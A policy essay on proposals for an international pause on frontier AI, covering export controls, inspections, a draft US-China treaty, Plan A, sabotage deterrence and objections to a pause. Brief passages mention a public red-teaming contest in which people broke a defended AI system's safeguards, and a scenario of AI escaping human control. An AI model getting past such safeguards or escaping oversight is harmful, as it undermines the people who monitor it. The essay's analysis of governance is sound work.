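The November rule could deprive China of a lot of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad and get another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. According to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese connection.

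Smuggling can supply enough chips to matter. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Wall Street Journal reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, though industry insiders say these fall far short of what Chinese developers need.

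China can also make its own chips. Huawei planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, and DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware. If each chip did only a quarter of the useful work of an H100, a year's output would equal about 187,000 H100s, more than enough for the 5 × 10²⁶ run in the earlier example. Huawei would have to connect most of those chips and divert them from other customers, but the United States could not prevent the run by refusing to sell chips.

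Export controls can still make such runs rarer and slower. The Wall Street Journal puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the controls also encourage China to build a supply chain that American export licensing can't control, which would weaken the threat of withholding chips in a future pause.

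Scher and Thiergart defend export controls partly because the controls keep chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments to persuade and inspect. If China joined a pause, inspectors would also have to monitor its chip factories. China has few plants that can make advanced chips, so monitoring them would be easier than searching the whole country for data centres, but Beijing would have to let foreigners inspect an industry it is building to escape foreign control.

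### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Chip controls and inspections would require companies and governments to reveal more than they do now. An inspector who reads code may learn how to build a rival's model, and a spy might use a network tap to steal the data passing between chips. A register of data centres would also be a list of targets, which is the kind of danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

Baker and colleagues argue that devices could analyse the data inside a site and report only whether the site complied. Both countries would examine the devices beforehand. Small users would be exempt because the system would cover only computations that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart see physical access as a temporary substitute until such devices are ready. This would let a pause begin sooner but would expose more secrets in its first years.

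Imperfect devices can still be useful, but governments can't rely on them until they exist. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats will probably be able to get around the on-chip and external devices until engineers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilot projects and attempts to break the designs. This work might also make monitoring cheaper, and in Gan's model cheaper monitoring lets a pause last longer. Companies and governments could start the work now, without agreeing to a pause.

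## What do the proposed agreements put in place of a central authority?

No government has signed an agreement that would enforce a pause, but researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed several. Most depend on the United States and China, because a pause would not last if either refused to join. The proposals differ over whether developers should stop now or wait for a clear sign of danger, and over who could punish violators.

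| Proposal | Rule | Jurisdiction | Detection | Judgment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; limits on research | National law in each member state | Chip registers, inspectors, spies, whistleblowers | A council of the US and China | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Plan A | Joint US-China limits on frontier AI | The two governments | Audited data centres, published research | The two governments | Loss of the cheat's chips |
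| Conditional treaty | Development stops if audits find too much risk | National law | National AI safety institutes | The same institutes | Largely unsettled |
| Treaties drafted before a crisis | Written now, adopted after a disaster | National emergency powers | Safety institutes and company reports | Joint investigations | Left for later |
| Industry standards body | Shared safety standards | Member companies only | Evaluators and incident reports | The body itself | Bad publicity, unless a law adds more |
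| Threatened sabotage | No bid for AI dominance | None needed | Espionage | Each rival for itself | Cyberattacks, then military strikes |

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty has no end date because Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that making superintelligence safe could take decades. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

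Members would outlaw any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the size at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the proposed limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Companies could keep running those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and could use only training methods from an approved list. Either inspector could refuse, so each country could hold up the other's new models.

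The treaty would also cover small groups of chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to declare the chips and keep them in a monitored building. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but the timetable Scher and colleagues give elsewhere doesn't cover the smallest of these clusters until the second year.

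The treaty also restricts research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them, because advances in these areas would weaken the compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. If that rate continued for five years, a single H100 could then train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today in about seven weeks. Researchers could still work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

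An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and it would act by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, keep the register of chips and propose new limits. The body's director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting seemed dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

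### What would happen after a breach?

Suppose Chinese officials suspect that a company is secretly training a forbidden model in Texas. The draft gives them a series of steps.

| Step | Time allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| China complains to the US government and the council | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Any member can complain |
| Inspectors visit the site at short notice | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 visits a year per country | The council, by consensus |
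| The council finds a breach and orders closer monitoring or the surrender of chips | None set | The council, by consensus |
| Trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans, appeal to the UN Security Council | Before force, except in an emergency | Individual members |
| Cyberattack, seizure of chips or military strike | Must end once the threat has gone | Any member with credible evidence; the council reviews it afterwards |

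The two council members would have much the same protection as permanent members of the Security Council. The United States could block the inspection in Texas, then block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each government gather its own evidence and act on it without the council's permission. In practice, each superpower would rely on its own threats to make the other comply. A Chinese strike on Texas could start a nuclear war, so China would be more likely to leave the treaty and resume training.

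The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a company with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, before the US government had to acknowledge the complaint. On the same assumptions, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100s about two months, which would leave time for an inspection if both governments allowed one.

The draft justifies pre-emptive force as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members of the AI treaty would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty.

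### Investors, companies and countries that refuse

The treaty could bind a sovereign investor through its government. Members must not assist prohibited research, and the draft counts funding as assistance. If the UAE joined, its sovereign investor, MGX, could not pay for a secret laboratory in another country. MGX could keep its shares in OpenAI, which could still sell access to existing models.

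A private company would keep its chips and its customers but lose the prospect of much better models. The technical body could allow larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. If the US government seized chips outright, it would have to compensate the owners under the Fifth Amendment.

If the UAE refused to join, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines to make them, though its companies could still rent monitored chips abroad. Members could also freeze the assets of Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX. The UAE would probably take that threat seriously, because Abu Dhabi plans to put most of MGX's portfolio into American projects. These measures would have much less effect on a country with few foreign investments and its own chip factories.

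Smaller members would have little say. The council could amend the treaty without their consent. A member that objected could only leave, and it would first have to give twelve months' notice and give up its large chip clusters. Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, but few countries recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

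The two governments would build up to all this in stages. Each would first promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, banks and hospitals. They would then open secure channels, describe their most consequential systems to each other once a year, and give notice of large training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after testing ways to check compliance. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage.

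### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal, under which neither country would have to worry that the other was cutting corners.

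Frontier research would pause for only part of the ten years. Semafor describes a temporary pause that gives the industry time to build safeguards. An unsigned summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the pause in the mid-2030s, after AI systems have reached the level of human geniuses.

According to the same summary, the two governments would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips and audit the sites that hold them. The untracked chips could still be enough for a large training run. If the world had chips equal to 20 million H100s, 1.5 per cent would equal 300,000. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in three months would need between about 64,000 and 160,000, depending on how efficiently they worked. A cheat would have to gather that many chips and connect them without anyone noticing, which is much harder than hiding them in separate warehouses.

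Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would do nearly the opposite, stopping people from publishing the most dangerous research. Openness would help America and China check each other's work, and it would address the Chinese complaint that a pause freezes America's lead. Sovereign investors might also welcome it, since companies they backed could catch up. But a secret project could use the same research, and American developers would lose trade secrets that cost them billions of dollars.

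The plan's penalty for cheating is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side stands to lose its computing power. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe gentler ways to get a similar effect. The two countries could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or put the data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Either would let a government respond to cheating without firing missiles. But a hacker or a nervous official could set off a kill switch when nobody had cheated.

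China would still have to agree. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have ruled out asking China. The Center for American Progress quotes him on 8 September 2026: "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause." The Center wants the administration to raise the subject with Beijing anyway.

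### Stopping only when the danger appears

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional treaty that would let development continue until an agreed danger sign appeared. Developers whose training runs passed a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

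This design could appeal to governments that disagree about the danger. An optimistic government would see little to lose by signing, because it would expect the danger sign never to appear, while a worried government would get a promise it could invoke if the sign did appear. But if it appeared, the country in the lead would have the most to lose by stopping and the strongest reason to dispute the test.

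Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Tests might reveal that a model is dangerous only after it exists, and governments would then have to control its use as well as the next training run.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar idea to the United States alone. The government would specify in advance the point at which automating AI research becomes a severe risk. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would bind American companies only loosely and would not bind foreign investors or governments. Fist and colleagues are not sure the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly, but they would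 develop verification technology now so that a deal remains possible.

### Treaties kept ready for a disaster

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI disaster makes the harm from inaction too great to accept. Their paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommends that governments draft treaties now, in separate parts that they can combine to suit whatever goes wrong, and agree on "red lines" that would trigger a response. Their precedent is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft existed years before political conditions allowed countries to adopt the amendment in 2016.

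Disasters don't always produce agreements. Governments adopted new international rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but they achieved much less after COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most useful when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, and experts and institutions are already in place to respond. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 met few of these conditions. They mostly hurt particular companies and agencies in the United States and Australia, and were followed by a voluntary accord and an incident channel.

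In the most practical part of the plan, governments would pass laws giving themselves emergency powers that took effect when a stated event occurred, with courts and legislators to prevent abuse. Officials could demand information from companies and temporarily restrict their operations. Such a law would fill the gap in the US government's authority over AI training, regardless of who owned the company's shares, but it would not apply to developers abroad. The draft treaties would leave enforcement and limits on sovereignty for governments to settle later, although rivals find these the hardest parts to agree on. The first disaster serious enough to make them agree might also come too late, for instance if an AI system had already escaped human control.

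### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis has suggested international institutions much stronger than existing ones. In early 2025 he described a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, together with an inspectorate like the IAEA and a UN-style body to decide how people should use the results. The standards body that Google DeepMind is now planning with OpenAI and Anthropic is far more modest. It could write rules and collect incident reports, but only from companies that chose to take part.

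American nuclear operators set up a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It inspects and grades plants, and every US nuclear utility belongs to it. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) found that the institute had improved safety, partly because a federal regulator with the power to close plants backed it. An AI standards body could gain similar influence if governments bought models only from certified companies, or if chipmakers could sell large orders only to them. Sovereign investors could also require certification before investing. Without such backing, a company that wanted to keep training could leave the body.

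### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a way to restrain a country that will not sign any agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang leads AI development at Meta. They argued that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project because they could not risk letting it succeed. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, then turn to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to start such a project.

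MAIM needs no treaty, inspectors or council, and it applies to everyone equally. If MGX and OpenAI funded a data centre that a foreign military regarded as a threat, a missile strike would hit both companies' investments. That risk might deter investors and insurers. But MAIM is meant to stop one country from dominating the others, so it would not stop several countries from advancing together at a dangerous speed.

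Each government would also decide for itself what counted as a bid for dominance. It would have to sabotage a rival's AI before the AI was finished, relying on intelligence that might be wrong, whereas a country retaliating against a nuclear attack already knows it has been attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make their threats clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, which would reduce mistakes and casualties.

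Sabotage might only delay a determined state. After the Osirak raid, Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack had made Saddam Hussein more committed to getting a bomb. An AI developer could recover faster if it kept copies of its models elsewhere and could find more chips. The threat of sabotage would also deter the United States and China only if each believed that the other would attack a nuclear-armed country to stop an AI project.

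### Who decides when a pause ends?

Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the restrictions continue until the United States and China both agree to relax them, so either country could keep them in place indefinitely. Under Finke's five-year limit, the restrictions would presumably end if the parties couldn't agree to extend them, so a single country could end them by refusing. Much of the argument about exit is over whether the government that wants to continue the pause or the one that wants to end it should have to persuade the other.

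Finke would gradually raise the compute limit when certain conditions were met, but finds problems with most of the conditions people suggest. A period without AI accidents would show little about the safety of more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts might weigh unemployment or human extinction differently from the governments it advised. If the pause could end only after countries had set up a joint AI project, any country whose participation was essential could keep the pause in place by refusing to join.

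Technical tests are not ready either. Finke describes a contest in which the public tried to make a well-defended AI system produce harmful answers. Several people got past its defences on all ten test cases within five days. He therefore leaves a new organisation to draft the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The organisation could only propose them, because some governments would find them too strict and others too lax.

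A company might argue that a much shorter pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and people would have to trust the systems' work before knowing how to make them trustworthy.

A country might also want to leave early. Finke would allow this on four months' notice, but would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI. The other draft requires twelve months' notice, which gives members time to remove the departing country's chips. Brazil or the UAE might accept that, but the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials supervise the destruction of its largest data centres as a condition of leaving.

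### The case against

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause in some countries would shift the work to others. Researchers who cared least about safety would emigrate, and companies would rent chips in countries that had not joined. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US-China pause without worldwide enforcement. Belrose concluded that governments should not attempt a pause, while Scher and colleagues conclude that it has to be global.

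Belrose also thought a pause would slow safety research, because researchers learn by experimenting on the newest models. They would still have models whose behaviour they can't fully explain or control, which should keep them busy for several years, but they would learn less about dangers that appear only in more capable systems. Companies would accumulate chips during the pause, Belrose added, and AI might improve abruptly afterwards. This danger is easier to reduce, since the draft treaty lets the council cap chip production.

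Delaying AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A pause would still prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused if each year of it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 14,000. But if AI could prevent two-thirds of all deaths, for example by slowing ageing, each year would have to lower that chance by about half a percentage point, and a ten-year pause by about five points. People who expect enormous benefits from AI therefore need strong evidence that a pause makes AI safer.

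The objection most relevant to enforcement is Matthew Barnett's. He argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that as computing gets cheaper, more people become able to break a pause, and governments eventually need something like a global police state to maintain it. He later co-founded a company that aims to automate work with AI. The calculation of what one H100 might do in five years supports his argument, unless the research ban holds. To enforce the ban, the draft treaty would have officials interview researchers and track where they work.

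Such powers could last a long time. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make tyranny more durable, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. The council in the draft treaty would fall short of a world government because it would have no army or police of its own, and its two members would be rivals with little wish to strengthen each other. But if the two agreed to change the rules, other countries would have to accept the change or give up their largest computers.

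Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the system, but think that continuing to develop AI is more dangerous. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to people who think the benefits of AI will spread among many competing companies, as those of earlier technologies did.

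Building a pause in stages offers some protection. Governments could share information and test inspections for years before giving anyone the power to shut down a data centre, and could stop if officials misused what they had learned. A time limit offers more protection, and Barnett himself considered a brief pause much less harmful than an indefinite one. Governments tend to renew temporary powers, and the US Congress has extended the Defense Production Act more than 50 times since 1950, but a five-year pause would be harder to extend because the United States and China would both have to agree.
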